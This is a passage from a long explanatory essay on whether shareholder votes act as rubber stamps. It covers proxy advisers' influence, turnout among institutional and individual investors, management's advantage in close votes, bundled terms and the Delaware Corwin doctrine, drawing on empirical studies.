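The share of proposals that fail is the share that are bad multiplied by the catch rate. This is 2% × 100% in one column and 20% × 10% in the other, which both equal 2%. Any other pair with the same product would also give a 98% pass rate. Voters who refused 2% of proposals at random would produce the same rate, though most of their refusals would be mistakes.

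Careless and careful voters would produce the same pass rate, so observing it shouldn't change anyone's view of which kind is more likely. Counting more votes doesn't help, because both kinds would still pass 98% of 10,000 proposals.

Checking the quality of approved proposals can help tell the two cases apart. None of the 980 approved proposals are bad when voters are careful, but 180 of them, or 18%, are bad when voters are careless. In the careless case, an expert who could reliably judge proposals would have a 98% chance of finding at least one bad one in a random sample of about 20. No such expert exists for mergers, so researchers often use the change in the company's share price, which is a rough guide because prices also move for other reasons.

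A more direct test would be to see how shareholders vote on proposals already known to be bad. The careful voters would refuse all of them and the careless voters one in ten. Nobody can put fake mergers on the ballot, but researchers can look at real proposals that some independent measure rates poorly. As with the UK mergers, a little extra dissent isn't enough if the proposals still pass.

A change in the number of bad proposals would also distinguish careful voters from careless ones. Suppose some other safeguard disappears, and 100 of the good proposals in each column become bad. If the catch rates stay the same, the careful voters' pass rate drops from 98% to 88%, while the careless voters' drops only to 97%.

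None of these tests measures deterrence. If an audit found no bad proposals, managers might have feared the vote, or they might never have wanted to propose anything bad. Telling these apart requires comparing similar decisions that do and don't need shareholder approval. If Matsusaka and Ozbas are right, the decisions that need approval should include fewer that destroy a lot of value, but not necessarily more that create it.

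## Who votes, who reads and who follows an adviser

Vote tallies combine all shareholders, so researchers can't use them to tell investors who study a proposal from those who approve it by habit. Records of how each investor voted are more useful for this. For years, researchers had such records mainly for mutual funds, but they now also have them for hedge funds, private wealth firms and other institutions, and for millions of individuals.

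### Institutions that may choose not to vote

Since July 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required institutional managers to report how they vote on executives' pay. Iliev and Lowry used these reports and those of mutual funds to study say-on-pay votes at 7,021 annual meetings from 2023 to 2025.

The 44% of institutional managers that vote includes every manager that voted at least some of its shares. Another 33% have a stated policy of not voting, which would apply even to a controversial merger. A further 14% have no such policy but didn't vote, and other managers reported the votes of the remaining 9%. The rates vary widely by type of manager:

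| Type of manager | Voted at least some shares | Has a policy of not voting |
|---|---|---|
| Activist investors | 81% | 2% |
| Other hedge funds | 73% | 9% |
| Banks, pension funds, insurers and other mixed managers | 40% | 31% |
| Private wealth firms | 29% | 64% |

These figures count managers rather than shares, and large managers vote more often than small ones. Managers also vote more often when they have more at stake, as rational apathy predicts. They vote on 42% of their smallest positions and 67% of their largest.

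When they do vote, institutional managers support management 86.9% of the time on average, almost the same as mutual funds (87.2%). But the difference between them depends on the size of the position. In the smallest fifth of positions, institutional managers are five percentage points more supportive than mutual funds, and in the largest fifth they are four points less supportive. On contentious votes, they are at least 15 points more supportive for small positions and between five and eight points less supportive for large ones.

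The pattern fits Iliev and Lowry's model, in which investors who do no research side with the board, except for mutual funds, which follow ISS. Small mutual funds are more likely than small institutional managers to vote with ISS at 99% or more of the companies they hold. Among private wealth firms that voted on at least ten pay proposals, 63% supported management at least 99% of the time.

That 63% is weaker evidence of rubber-stamping for firms that cast few votes. A careful voter who objected to one pay package in ten would still approve ten in a row about 35% of the time.

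Large institutional managers seem to be more selective than small ones. They vote in favour less often overall, and the gap widens at companies with warning signs, such as a poor share price, unusually high chief executive pay or a long-serving chief executive. Comparing votes at these companies is a rough way to test voters on proposals that an independent measure rates poorly. Large managers do better on this test, but only by a few percentage points, and average support in both groups stays above 80%.

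The contrast between small and large positions comes mostly from differences between small and large institutions. Within an institution's portfolio, support for management is higher on the biggest holdings, where research should be most worthwhile. Schwartz-Ziv also found that institutions are more likely to oppose executives' pay at companies that make up a small part of their portfolio. These institutions may be voting to keep access to management, or they may buy more of the companies they already like, but the voting records don't show their motives.

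### Fund managers with business to protect

Some institutions have a commercial reason to please management. A company's executives choose who runs its employees' retirement plan, and a fund manager that votes against them could lose the contract. In *Ties that Bind*, Cvijanović, Dasgupta and Zachariadis compared these contracts with the votes of the 29 largest fund families from 2003 to 2011. Families with a contract sided with management more often, but only on shareholder proposals. The effect was strongest in fairly close votes, where a contract raised support for management by more than 12%.

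The paper suggests that managers rarely need this kind of leverage to pass their own proposals, because they can rewrite or withdraw any that look likely to fail. So retirement contracts help explain why shareholder proposals fail, but not why management proposals pass.

Chuah, Joseph and van der Kroft (2026), in *Asset Manager Co-employment*, found a type of tie that does affect management proposals. When a company's executive also took a position at an asset manager, such as a board seat, the asset manager's support for that company's management rose by 6.8 percentage points, and by 9.2 points on pay proposals. These ties affect only about 1.5% of proposals, and the paper is an unfinished draft with a placeholder for one of its figures.

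Ties like these may also give funds useful information. Calluzzo and Kedia (2018), in *Mutual Fund Board Connections and Proxy Voting*, studied funds whose directors were also executives or directors of companies the funds invested in. The connected funds were more likely to support management when ISS opposed it. In close votes, the company's share price tended to rise when the connected funds' side won, which suggests that these funds had information ISS lacked. Both papers found no extra support before the tie began, so the funds are unlikely to have chosen directors from companies they already favored.

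### How individuals vote

Rational apathy should be strongest among individual investors. *Retail Shareholder Participation in the Proxy Process* (Brav, Cain and Zytnick, 2021) uses anonymized records from Broadridge, a company that processes shareholder votes, covering 46 million accounts and nearly 18,000 meetings from 2015 to 2017. Half of the accounts held less than about $14,000 of shares, and the median stake was around 0.13 millionths of a company.

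Only 7 million of the accounts voted even once in the three years. At the average meeting, 11% of accounts voted, and they held 32% of individuals' shares. Turnout was 3% in the smallest fifth of accounts and 15% in the largest fifth. Turnout was also higher at companies that were doing badly. In votes on mergers, it reached 18% of accounts and 46% of individuals' shares.

This pattern suggests that individual shareholders weigh the benefits of voting against the effort. But some voted even though they had almost no chance of affecting the result, and turnout was higher in counties where more people vote in political elections. Habit or a sense of duty probably explains some of the turnout.

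The individuals who voted were slightly more critical of management than other shareholders. With each account counted equally, their support for management proposals averaged 89%, compared with 95% among all votes cast. Their support averaged 76% on pay and 91% on mergers. At annual meetings, 42% of the accounts that voted opposed management on at least one item.

Small shareholders' dissent has little effect on results because larger accounts and institutions cast most of the votes. *The Big Thumb on the Scale* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2018) reports that institutions owned 70% of US public companies' shares in 2017 and voted 91% of them. Individuals owned the other 30% and voted 29% of them, so they cast about 12% of all votes.

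Individual shareholders, as a group, help management in close votes. Brav and colleagues calculated that if individuals had voted like other shareholders in votes near the threshold, 35 management proposals that passed would have failed, and 17 shareholder proposals that failed would have passed.

### Standing instructions

On the 2017 figures, individuals left about 21% of all shares unvoted, perhaps partly because voting took effort. Brav and colleagues noted in 2021 that institutions could give general guidelines for their votes, while individuals had to tell their broker how to vote on every item.

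A standing instruction removes this effort. The shareholder signs up once, and their shares count in every later vote unless they override or cancel the instruction. A shareholder who instructs that their shares follow the board's recommendation is approving proposals that nobody has written yet. Such a vote meets the first condition for a rubber stamp, because it would be the same whatever the proposal said.

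Even modest enrollment could change results. Suppose the owners of 72 million of a company's 100 million shares vote, and a management proposal that needs a majority of the votes cast fails with 48%. If the owners of another 7 million shares had signed a standing instruction to follow the board, support would have been about 53% and the proposal would have passed.

Standing instructions can still be reasonable. A shareholder who trusts the board, and would sell after losing that trust, might prefer giving a standing instruction to not voting at all. Standing instructions would also help companies pass the uncontroversial charter changes that now fail because too few shareholders vote. But unless many people override their instructions, the extra yes votes are no evidence of whether a particular proposal is good.

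### Who opens the filings

Visits to the SEC's website give some indication of whether a voter read the proposal, which the vote itself doesn't show. Companies file their proxy statements on Edgar, the SEC's public database, and researchers can link some of its visitors to particular institutions. *Investors' Attention to Corporate Governance* (Iliev, Kalodimos and Lowry, 2018) did this for 89 mutual fund families. The five largest opened the proxy statements of 24% of the companies they held. The figure is 29% in a later draft.

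The largest fund families voted at most of their companies without opening the proxy statement on Edgar. They may have read some of these documents elsewhere, such as on the company's website, but someone who opens a document of several hundred pages may read very little of it.

In the published version of their paper (2021), Iliev, Kalodimos and Lowry found that investors pay more attention to large companies and to meetings outside the busy spring season. Companies mostly don't choose meeting dates based on the quality of their proposals, so the drop in attention during spring suggests that workload limits scrutiny. The researchers used this drop to isolate the effect of reading, and found that reading was related to how investors monitor companies, both by speaking up and by selling their shares.

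Investors also read more when they have more at stake in a company. Gormley (2026), in *A Shared Interest*, found that institutions do more research, and are less likely to follow proxy advisers, when a company's bonds make up a larger share of their assets. The research then helps protect both their shares and their bonds.

### How many votes ISS moves

Investors who don't read the filings can buy advice from a firm that does. *Creating Controversy in Proxy Voting Advice* (2026) reports that ISS has more than 1,500 institutional clients, which vote at 50,000 meetings around the world. ISS and Glass Lewis together have over 90% of the market, according to *Market for Proxy Advice* (2025).

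Shareholders vote very differently when ISS objects. Brav and colleagues' data give average support from 2015 to 2017:

| Proposal and ISS recommendation | All votes | Individuals' votes |
|---|---|---|
| Management proposal, ISS in favor | 97% | 94% |
| Management proposal, ISS against | 76% | 87% |
| Shareholder proposal that management opposes, ISS in favor | 36% | 17% |
| Shareholder proposal that management opposes, ISS against | 8% | 14% |

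Support for management proposals was 21 percentage points lower when ISS opposed them, but ISS may not have caused the whole gap. An excessive pay package might lead ISS to object and also lead shareholders to vote against it for their own reasons. The gap was seven points among individuals, most of whom never see an ISS report, which suggests that some shareholders do object independently. But subtracting seven from 21 wouldn't isolate ISS's influence, because individuals may also be worse than other shareholders at spotting bad proposals.

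In a letter to the SEC, Malenko and Shen (2018) described a better method, a regression discontinuity, which they had used in a 2016 paper. It compares cases just above and just below a threshold to isolate the effect of crossing it. In 2010 and 2011, when ISS reviewed executives' pay, it first checked each company's total shareholder return. If the return was below the industry median over both one year and three years, ISS examined the company's pay more closely.

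Companies just below the median are much like those just above it, but ISS opposed pay at about 25% of the companies just below and 10% of those just above. If average shareholder support also dropped suddenly at the median, ISS's extra objections were the likely cause.

Malenko and Shen estimated that an objection from ISS reduced support by 25 percentage points. Crossing the line changed the recommendation for only about 15 companies in 100, so a 25-point effect would lower average support just below the line by about 3.75 points. Dividing that drop by the increase in the share of companies that received an objection (3.75 ÷ 0.15) gives the effect of one objection, 25 points.

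Several checks support the result. Neither chief executives' pay nor support for directors changed suddenly at the line. In 2012, after ISS stopped using the rule, the drop in support for pay disappeared.

The estimate strictly applies only to companies near the line, in two years of advisory votes. But Malenko and Shen think it may apply more widely, because the simple gap in support between companies that ISS opposed and those it backed was also about 25 points, and stayed between 25 and 29 points over time. The effect was larger at companies with many institutional owners that held small stakes or traded often. Such owners have little reason to do their own research.

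ISS looked harder at companies below the line, and some investors may have voted against pay because they learned of a real problem from its report. The 25-point effect therefore doesn't mean that a quarter of the votes follow ISS blindly. But companies just above the line had similar pay practices and drew fewer votes against, so many shareholders evidently didn't find the problems when ISS hadn't looked for them.

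### Support when ISS objects in 2026

ISS opposed pay at 36 S&P 500 companies in 2026, according to Maister and Sparling. Support at these companies averaged 64.9%. A third of them had a controlling shareholder or concentrated ownership, which kept their average support at about 81%. At the other 24, which were widely held, support averaged 56.9% and never rose above the mid-70s.

That average is about 35 points below the usual level of support, a larger gap than the 25 points that Malenko and Shen attributed to ISS. Several of these pay packages included very large one-time awards, so they were probably worse than the borderline ones in the earlier study. ISS may also have become more influential.

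Even so, most of the 36 companies won their votes, since only five companies in the S&P 500 lost. An objection from ISS usually makes the vote closer without defeating the pay package. The package fails only if many other investors also object.

ISS may do more to keep approval high than to lower it, because it usually agrees with management. In Iliev and Lowry's data, ISS supported the pay proposal in about 90% of cases where an institution voted. A fund that always followed ISS would approve about nine pay packages in ten without reading any of them.

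It's hard to tell how many funds follow an adviser. Cvijanović, Dasgupta and Zachariadis found that fund families agreed with ISS on 87% of management proposals, but ISS agreed with management on 85%. Most of this agreement therefore doesn't show whether the funds were following ISS, management or neither. Some institutions also pay an adviser to apply a tailored policy, so a fund that votes exactly as its adviser recommends might be following rules it wrote itself, even if nobody there looked at the particular proposal.

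### The case for sharing the work

The best defense of proxy advisers is that they do research hardly any investor would pay for alone. In *The proxy advisory industry*, Shu describes all but the largest investors as generally apathetic about governance, and notes that an adviser can gather information more cheaply because it serves many clients. Suppose it costs $5,000 to study one proposal properly. A fund that held 3,000 companies would have to spend $15 million to study one proposal at each. An adviser with 1,500 clients could cover the cost of studying a proposal by charging each client $3.33.

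Advisers may also be less powerful than they look because they listen to their clients. Choi, Fisch and Kahan (2010) concluded that much of ISS's influence comes from collecting the factors its subscribers already consider important. If investors dislike large one-time awards and ISS flags such awards, the investors are using ISS to apply their own views at thousands of companies.

This defense depends on the advice being good enough. Matsusaka and Shu (2022), in *Does Proxy Advice Allow Funds to Cast Informed Votes?*, tested whether advice led funds to vote like funds that had downloaded information about the company from Edgar before voting. From 2004 to 2017, advice from Glass Lewis generally moved funds toward the votes of those that had done this research, while advice from ISS more often moved them away.

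The test has a weakness, because funds that download filings may have different goals from those that don't, and a difference in their votes may reflect those goals rather than bad advice. *Market for Proxy Advice* raises the related concern that recommendations seem to lean toward the preferences of socially responsible investors, a fairly small part of the market.

### Pressure on the advisers

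US authorities have begun to challenge the power of proxy advisers. The Justice Department's antitrust division has withdrawn a 1987 letter in which it said it would not take enforcement action against ISS, according to Law360's *DOJ Pulls ISS Letter, Signals Possible Antitrust Enforcement*. The division cited "significant competition concerns" and signaled that it might now take such action.

The SEC has focused on the proxy advisers' clients. On December 3, 2026, its chair, Paul Atkins, said that a small group of advisers had gained outsized influence over companies in which they own no shares. EconoTimes' *SEC Chair Atkins Says Advisers Retain Responsibility for Proxy Votes* (2026) reports that he urged investment managers to rely less on any single source of advice and said they remain responsible for their votes even when they use an adviser.

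The day before, the SEC had published its *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers*, new guidance for firms that manage other people's investments. It restates that a firm with authority to vote must act in its client's best interest. But a firm doesn't have to accept that authority. Firms that run index funds and other passive strategies may stop voting, abstain or hand the decision to someone else (Almazora, 2026, *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients*).

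EconoTimes' *SEC Clarifies Advisers' Options for Handling Client Proxy Votes* (2026) adds that the client must agree to the arrangement. The options include pass-through voting, in which the fund's investors decide how to vote, and mirror voting, in which the fund splits its votes in the same proportions as other shareholders do.

Pass-through voting would move decisions from institutions that read some proxy statements to individuals, most of whom don't vote. Mirror voting would leave the percentages for and against unchanged but give more weight to the shareholders who still decide for themselves. Either could reduce the influence of proxy advisers without increasing the number of people who study proposals.

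Whether index funds mirror other shareholders' votes or don't vote could decide a merger. Suppose a merger needs approval from a majority of a company's 100 million outstanding shares, and index funds own 30 million of them. Other shareholders cast 50 million votes, 75% of them in favor. If the index funds don't vote, the merger gets 37.5 million votes and fails. If they mirror the other shareholders, they add 22.5 million votes in favor and the merger passes with 60 million, although nobody at the funds has judged the deal.

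## How management shapes the question and the count

Management writes its own proposals, decides which terms to combine in a single proposal, and campaigns for approval with the company's money. It can usually also see the count before voting closes. The effects of these advantages are hard to detect in a vote that passes with 95% support, but researchers have found clear signs of them in votes that end close to 50%.

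### Narrow wins and narrow losses

A company normally settles the wording of a proposal weeks before the meeting. Many large investors don't reveal how they will vote, and many ballots arrive in the last few days. Even a board that expects a close result can't predict whether support will be 49.7% or 50.3%. Over many close votes, narrow losses should therefore be about as common as narrow wins. If narrow wins are far more common, somebody probably influenced the results after the proposals went on the ballot.

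Choosing proposals carefully wouldn't produce such a gap. A board that drops its unpopular ideas will win more votes overall, but it can't select only the proposals that will narrowly exceed 50%.

Listokin (2007), in *Management Always Wins the Close Ones*, looked for this gap in 12,917 votes on management proposals at more than 2,700 US companies from 1997 to 2004. These are the counts for proposals that needed a simple majority of the votes:

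| Distance from 50% | Narrow wins | Narrow losses |
|---|---|---|
| Within half a percentage point | 28 | 2 |
| Within one point | 47 | 5 |
| Within three points | 100 | 15 |

The paper's introduction gives 33 wins within one point instead of 47. Listokin estimated that a split as uneven as 100 to 15 would occur by chance less than one time in a billion. Nearly all the close votes were about stock options for executives or directors, so the people campaigning for a yes often stood to gain personally.

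Babenko, Choi and Sen (2022), in *Management (of) Proposals*, found the same pattern in 26,981 management proposals from 2003 to 2015. Narrow wins were about 3.5 times as common as narrow losses. They left out director elections, the choice of auditors and legally required say-on-pay votes.

Babenko and colleagues also estimated how many results management had changed. They fitted a smooth curve to the results more than ten points from the passing threshold, then extended it across the middle to predict how many proposals would narrowly fail. The actual number was 64.5% lower. They conclude that management altered the outcome of about that share of its proposals headed for a narrow defeat, with a margin of error from 52% to 76%. The figure includes any proposals that management withdrew to avoid losing, as well as those it managed to pass.

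The estimate was 76% at companies where institutions owned few of the shares and 33% where they owned many. The gap was also wider for proposals that ISS opposed, which suggests that management often rescued its weaker ones. Babenko and colleagues found a wider gap at small companies, but Listokin found that large ones were more likely to win a close vote.

### How a losing vote becomes a winning one

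The company's main advantage is information. Broadridge, which processes most of the votes, typically sends the company a daily count in the last 15 days before an annual meeting, and may tell it which large investors haven't voted yet. A company that is behind can then hire a solicitation firm to telephone shareholders, typically for $4.50 to $6.50 per call. The company can concentrate on people likely to vote yes. Brav and colleagues found that individual investors tend to help management in close votes. Opponents have to campaign with their own money, while other shareholders free-ride.

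Companies must file extra campaign material with the SEC, so researchers can see who used it. Narrow wins outnumbered narrow losses by more at companies that had sent such material after the original proxy statement. Babenko and colleagues read the filings for proposals that ended within one point of the threshold. Some 40% urged shareholders to vote, 35% clarified the proposal or gave new information about it, and 29% repeated the case for it. (A filing could do several of these things.)

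In 10% of the filings, management changed the proposal, for example by cutting the number of new shares or placing tighter conditions on stock grants. The need for approval improved the terms, so these votes weren't rubber stamps. New information may also have given some shareholders good reasons to support a proposal. The 65% estimate therefore measures how often management avoided a narrow defeat, and only some of those cases went against shareholders' interests.

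Management can also get more time before a vote by adjourning the meeting. It needs shareholders' permission, which it requests in a separate ballot item. At Jarden Corporation's annual meeting on May 28, 2009, shareholders elected the directors, ratified the auditor and approved an adjournment. Management then postponed only the vote on a new stock plan. A week later, the plan passed by a margin of less than 0.3%.

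When the ballot included a request for the power to adjourn the meeting, narrow wins outnumbered narrow losses by about 8.5 to 1, compared with 3.2 to 1 when it didn't. Where shareholders granted the request, the ratio was about 32 to 1, though that figure is rough because only 3.8% of the proposals were in this group. The higher ratios may also partly reflect companies asking for the power when they already expect a close vote and plan to campaign hard. Adjournment can't be the whole explanation, because narrow wins still outnumber narrow losses at meetings without it.

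Courts have put some limits on this tactic. Listokin describes a Delaware case from 2000 in which Peerless Systems was about to lose a vote on new shares for executives' options. It adjourned the vote, contacted shareholders who were likely to support it, and then won. The court held that such conduct breached the directors' duties unless they had a compelling justification.

Withdrawing a proposal is simpler, and it leaves no defeat on record. Management withdrew 7.8% of its proposals in Babenko and colleagues' data, but nearly half of those were "other business" items, which companies drop when there is nothing else to discuss. Withdrawals also can't explain the whole pattern. The data show too few results just below the threshold and too many just above it, and withdrawals could produce only the first.

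Some alleged methods are more troubling. When Hewlett-Packard sought shareholder approval to buy Compaq, opponents accused its management of threatening to take investment banking business away from Deutsche Bank unless the bank's fund managers voted yes. A court didn't find enough evidence for the claim.

Listokin also considered whether companies influence the count. The person who counts the votes usually works for the company, and somebody must decide when the polls close and whether to accept ballots with mistakes. Such decisions can move only a few votes, so they would explain why the gap is so sharp at exactly 50%. But apart from cases like Peerless, Listokin had no direct evidence of irregular counting.

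He had more evidence against another explanation, that brokers had supplied the missing votes. Until mid-2003, brokers could vote on many executive stock plans for clients who sent no instructions, and they nearly always sided with management. After the rule changed, management still won 10 of the 11 votes on executive pay that ended within three points of 50%. The later data from Babenko and colleagues weaken the broker explanation further.

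### Whether shareholders gain from narrow wins

Management often knows more about a proposal than shareholders do, so shareholders could benefit when management saves it from a narrow defeat. Babenko and colleagues tested this by looking at share prices around the meeting. Over seven days, the company's shares rose by 2.8% to 5.3% relative to the market after a management proposal narrowly failed, and fell by 0.8% to 1.3% after one narrowly passed.

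Both results are consistent with investors believing that these proposals are harmful and will probably pass. Suppose a proposal would reduce a company's value by 6%, and investors think it has an 80% chance of passing. The share price will already be about 4.8% lower before the vote. If the proposal fails, the price recovers that 4.8%, and if it passes, the price falls by the remaining 1.2%. If investors expected the proposal to increase the company's value, the price would fall when it failed and rise when it passed.

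This is reasonable evidence that the average closely contested proposal was bad for shareholders, but there are few narrow defeats, and they may differ from narrow wins in other ways. The price rise could also partly reflect investors discovering that the company's shareholders were willing to resist management. We can learn little from price changes about proposals that pass easily, because investors expect them to pass and the price hardly moves.

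### Votes on shareholders' own proposals

The same pattern appears in reverse when management wants a proposal to fail. In *Are Shareholder Votes Rigged?*, Bach and Metzger (2016) studied 4,442 shareholder proposals on corporate governance from 2003 to 2016. Among votes decided by less than one percentage point, rejections outnumbered approvals by about 75%. Using a curve-fitting method like that of Babenko and colleagues, they estimate that 11% of the proposals rejected by less than ten percentage points would have passed without management's influence. They say that what they call manipulation need not be illegal.

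The timing is consistent with their explanation. Before 2003, companies carried out only 26% of the shareholder proposals that won a majority, so managers had little reason to fight over a few votes. The rate then rose to about 70%. Bach and Metzger found no significant gap at 50% before the change and a large one after it. Listokin, whose data mostly come from the earlier period, also found no gap for shareholder proposals.

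Management seems to have fought hardest against proposals that threatened its own position. The gap appeared for the types of proposal that ISS usually supports, such as removing takeover defenses, and for those that companies usually carry out after losing the vote. It did not appear for proposals submitted by institutions, which may have had the money and skill to campaign effectively themselves.

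The extra votes for management probably didn't come from large mutual funds, which were more likely to oppose management in the votes it narrowly won. Turnout was unusually high in those votes, so Bach and Metzger suspect that companies brought in friendly individual shareholders. They also found that chief executives were more likely to exercise stock options, which gave them more shares to vote, when they expected a contested proposal.

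Access to the running vote count also matters. In 2013, some JPMorgan shareholders proposed that the bank stop letting one person serve as both chair and chief executive. Broadridge refused to give them the count, even though they had paid it to distribute their materials. A narrow loss can hurt a proposal's supporters, because a proposal that just misses a majority has only about a 10% chance of winning one in the next five years.

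The published version of *How Close Are Close Shareholder Votes?* (Bach and Metzger, 2019) reports similar patterns in say-on-pay votes and director elections, which Babenko and colleagues left out. Management's advantage in close votes therefore extends beyond stock plans.

### What close votes imply for the rest

Last-minute campaigning can't explain why management wins most votes, because most aren't close. Average support in Babenko and colleagues' data was about 84%, far more than a few days of telephone calls could produce. Their curve suggests that about 266 extra proposals, only 1% of the sample, ended up within ten points above the passing threshold. Without those extra wins, about 4% of proposals would have failed instead of 3%.

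The effort companies put into close votes is also evidence that approval isn't automatic. Management would have no reason to pay for calls, adjourn meetings or improve its offer if shareholders would approve anything.

But the gap at 50% shows only influence aimed at the threshold. If management raised support by five points in every vote, there would be no gap. It could do this by acquiring more shares before the record date, or by making proposals when shareholders are in a good mood. Babenko and colleagues found that companies make more proposals after their shares have performed well.

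Management's record in close votes may also keep other votes from becoming close. A shareholder has to pay for a campaign against a proposal, and may not bother if management nearly always wins when the vote is close. The proposal then passes easily. Listokin therefore thinks the harm extends beyond the few close votes, though nobody has measured how far.

### Several terms, one decision

Even an honestly counted vote can mislead about what shareholders want if it combines questions they would rather decide separately. A company can bundle a term that shareholders dislike with one that they want. Suppose a merger would gain shareholders $100 million, but only if they also approve a favor to the largest shareholder that costs the others $30 million. The package is still worth $70 million to them, so careful voters would approve it even if they didn't want the favor.

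*Understanding the (Ir)Relevance of Shareholder Votes on M&A Deals* (Cox, Mondino and Thomas, 2020) describes how the cable company Charter Communications made its attractive purchases of Time Warner Cable and Bright House Networks depend on shareholders approving two arrangements with its largest shareholder, Liberty Broadband. The arrangements would give Liberty new shares and more voting power. Shareholders approved them, and one shareholder later sued.

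In 2017, a Delaware court refused to treat the vote as proof that shareholders considered the arrangements fair. It called the vote "structurally coercive" because shareholders had to accept the arrangements or lose the purchases. The coercion came from how the directors had set up the choice, not from any threat. The court reasoned that if such a vote excused the directors, they could attach a self-serving term to any popular deal.

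A federal rule limits bundling but doesn't prevent it. Until 1992, companies could combine related matters in a single vote. The SEC then required the proxy card to let shareholders vote on each separate matter. But a company may still make one item conditional on another, as Charter did. Shareholders can then show which part they dislike, but they can't reject it and keep the rest. The SEC said it allowed this because the effect of shareholder approval is generally a question of state law. Cox and colleagues think it was also being cautious, because a federal court had recently struck down another of its rules on voting.

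Some business groups and lawyers objected to the 1992 rule, arguing that a single vote on related matters can serve a legitimate purpose. For example, a buyer might refuse to complete a merger unless the target also changes its charter. Separate votes would then seem to give shareholders a choice they don't have.

A merger with no extra terms can create similar pressure. Suppose a company's shares trade at $20, a buyer offers $26, and a better search by the directors would have produced an offer of $30. Shareholders can't vote on the $30 offer. If they think the price will fall back to $20 without a deal, they should approve the sale at $26, even if they know the directors did a poor job.

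In 1995, the Delaware Supreme Court ruled in a case about the railroad company Santa Fe Pacific, whose board had used defensive measures against a bid from Union Pacific while pursuing a merger with Burlington. Shareholders approved the merger, but the court held that they hadn't approved the defensive measures, because their only choice was between Burlington and no deal.

If shareholders refuse a deal, the buyer may raise its offer, sometimes under pressure from activists, or another bidder may appear. But most shareholders can't count on either when they vote.

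### Questions that never reach the ballot

Management has less control over shareholder proposals, because an SEC rule lets qualifying investors place proposals in the company's proxy statement. The company can exclude a proposal on certain grounds, such as that it concerns ordinary business. CrowdStrike excluded one because it conflicted with the company's own proposal.

Until recently, a company that wanted to exclude a shareholder proposal usually asked the SEC's staff to confirm that it had a legal basis. If the staff agreed, they promised not to recommend enforcement action. This gave shareholders an outside check without the cost of a lawsuit.

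In November 2025, the SEC's staff largely withdrew from these disputes for the 2026 season. It said it was short of resources after the government shutdown and companies already had plenty of guidance. It would still give its view on whether a proposal was improper under state law, but by June 2026 no company had asked it to. Companies still had to notify the SEC and the investor before excluding a proposal.

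Zepralka, Perry and colleagues (2026) counted about 191 exclusion notices by June in *The 2026 Proxy Season*, and some 158 (83%) received a "no objection" response. The staff had stopped giving its views on most exclusions, so this response was not a finding that the company was right.

Companies don't seem to have taken much advantage of the change. Zepralka and colleagues report that companies did not exclude proposals at a materially higher rate, and that about 70% of the proposals received went to a vote, up from 66% the year before. Fear of lawsuits was one reason for their restraint, and investors did sue a few companies.

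However, the number of proposals submitted fell from 951 to about 789. Some investors may have held back because they expected companies to exclude their proposals, but the political climate had also become more hostile to environmental and social proposals, so the drop isn't a good measure of the policy's effect. As of June, it was unclear whether the staff would resume its role the following season. The SEC was also working on changes to the rule, and its chair had called for a "fundamental reassessment" of the rule's premise.

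### Who owns the target by the time of the vote

Announcing a merger can change who votes on it. If an acquirer offers $26 for shares that traded at $20, the price might jump to $25, a little below the offer because the deal could still fall through. Many long-term investors sell at this point, taking most of the gain and avoiding the remaining risk. They often sell to merger arbitrageurs, who specialize in holding shares between a deal's announcement and its completion. Arbitrageurs who buy at $25 gain $1 a share if the deal closes and could lose $5 or more if it doesn't.

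An arbitrageur who paid $25 has little reason to ask whether the directors could have got $30. Investors who think the price is too low might ask, but experienced proxy solicitors told Cox and colleagues that long-term investors unhappy with a deal would generally rather sell than organize opposition.

Cox and colleagues measured this turnover in 852 mergers. They classified an institution as short-term if it replaced its whole portfolio more than once a year on average. Between the last quarterly report before the announcement and the first one after it, short-term investors' share of the target's institutional holdings rose by an average of 11 percentage points. Institutions owned about two-thirds of the average target, so the increase equaled roughly 7% of all its shares.

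In the 20 deals with the biggest shifts, the increase was between about 40 and just over 50 points. Shareholders approved all 20. The paper's often-repeated figure of 40% to 50% comes from these extreme cases and refers to shares held by institutions, not all of the target's stock.

Deals with larger shifts were more likely to be completed. Adjusted for deal size, form of payment and other factors, the chance of completion was 91% with an average-sized shift and about 88% with no shift. Cox and colleagues interpret this as the effect of arbitrageurs' votes.

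The votes may explain only part of it, since arbitrageurs make money by choosing deals that are likely to succeed. The researchers tried to account for this using the gap between the offer and the market price, which is wider for riskier deals, but arbitrageurs may know things that the price doesn't reflect. Of the 852 deals, 79 (9%) fell through, a far higher share than target shareholders normally vote down, so most of the failures probably had other causes, such as a competing bid. Boards may, however, have withdrawn some deals that they expected shareholders to reject.

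Arbitrageurs also bought less in deals where a conflict of interest was more likely, such as when the buyer already owned more than 5% of the target. So their influence may be weaker where a skeptical vote matters most.

Some long-term investors have mixed motives too. A mutual fund that owns shares in both the buyer and the target can gain from a deal that underpays the target if the buyer benefits enough. Cox and colleagues cite research showing that institutions with stakes in both companies were more likely to vote for mergers that drew a negative stock market reaction.

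### When approval protects the directors

Shareholder approval of a merger can also protect the directors from lawsuits, under a rule from the Delaware Supreme Court's *Corwin v. KKR Financial Holdings LLC* (2015). The investment firm KKR had bought KKR Financial, a separately listed company that a KKR affiliate managed, for $2.6 billion. Some of KKR Financial's shareholders sued, claiming that the directors had failed to seek better terms. KKR owned less than 1% of KKR Financial and couldn't appoint its directors, so the court did not treat KKR as a controlling shareholder.

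The court dismissed the case because shareholders had approved the merger. The law firm Wachtell Lipton (2015), which welcomed the decision, explained that it applies to suits for damages after a merger has closed. If a majority of the disinterested shareholders approved the deal in a fully informed and uncoerced vote, judges must apply the business judgment rule. They then presume that the directors acted properly, which makes a claim against them very hard to win. This protection doesn't cover mergers with a controlling shareholder, for which Delaware has stricter rules.

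The court's defense is that shareholders are better placed than judges to decide whether a deal is good, because they have their own money at stake and judges have no special skill in business. Lawsuits are also expensive, and the fear of them can make directors too cautious. In a passage that Cox and colleagues quote, the court said that disinterested shareholders "can easily protect themselves at the ballot box by simply voting no".

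Cox and colleagues see this as another form of bundling. The shareholders in the $26 deal have good reason to vote yes even if the directors' carelessness cost them $4 a share, but under *Corwin* the same vote also makes it very hard to recover the $4. The critics would prefer a separate vote on whether to excuse the directors, after shareholders have received an explanation of the accusations.

KKR Financial's shareholders received less clear information. According to Cox and colleagues, the 235-page proxy statement never mentioned that a vote for the merger would also excuse the directors' conduct. It described other buyers as highly unlikely to be interested, partly because ending KKR's management contract would require a fee, but left out that the fee was only about 1% of the price. A close reader could still have learned a good deal from the statement, which described the directors'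 ties to KKR and the lawsuits against the deal, and reported that the independent directors had negotiated a higher price.

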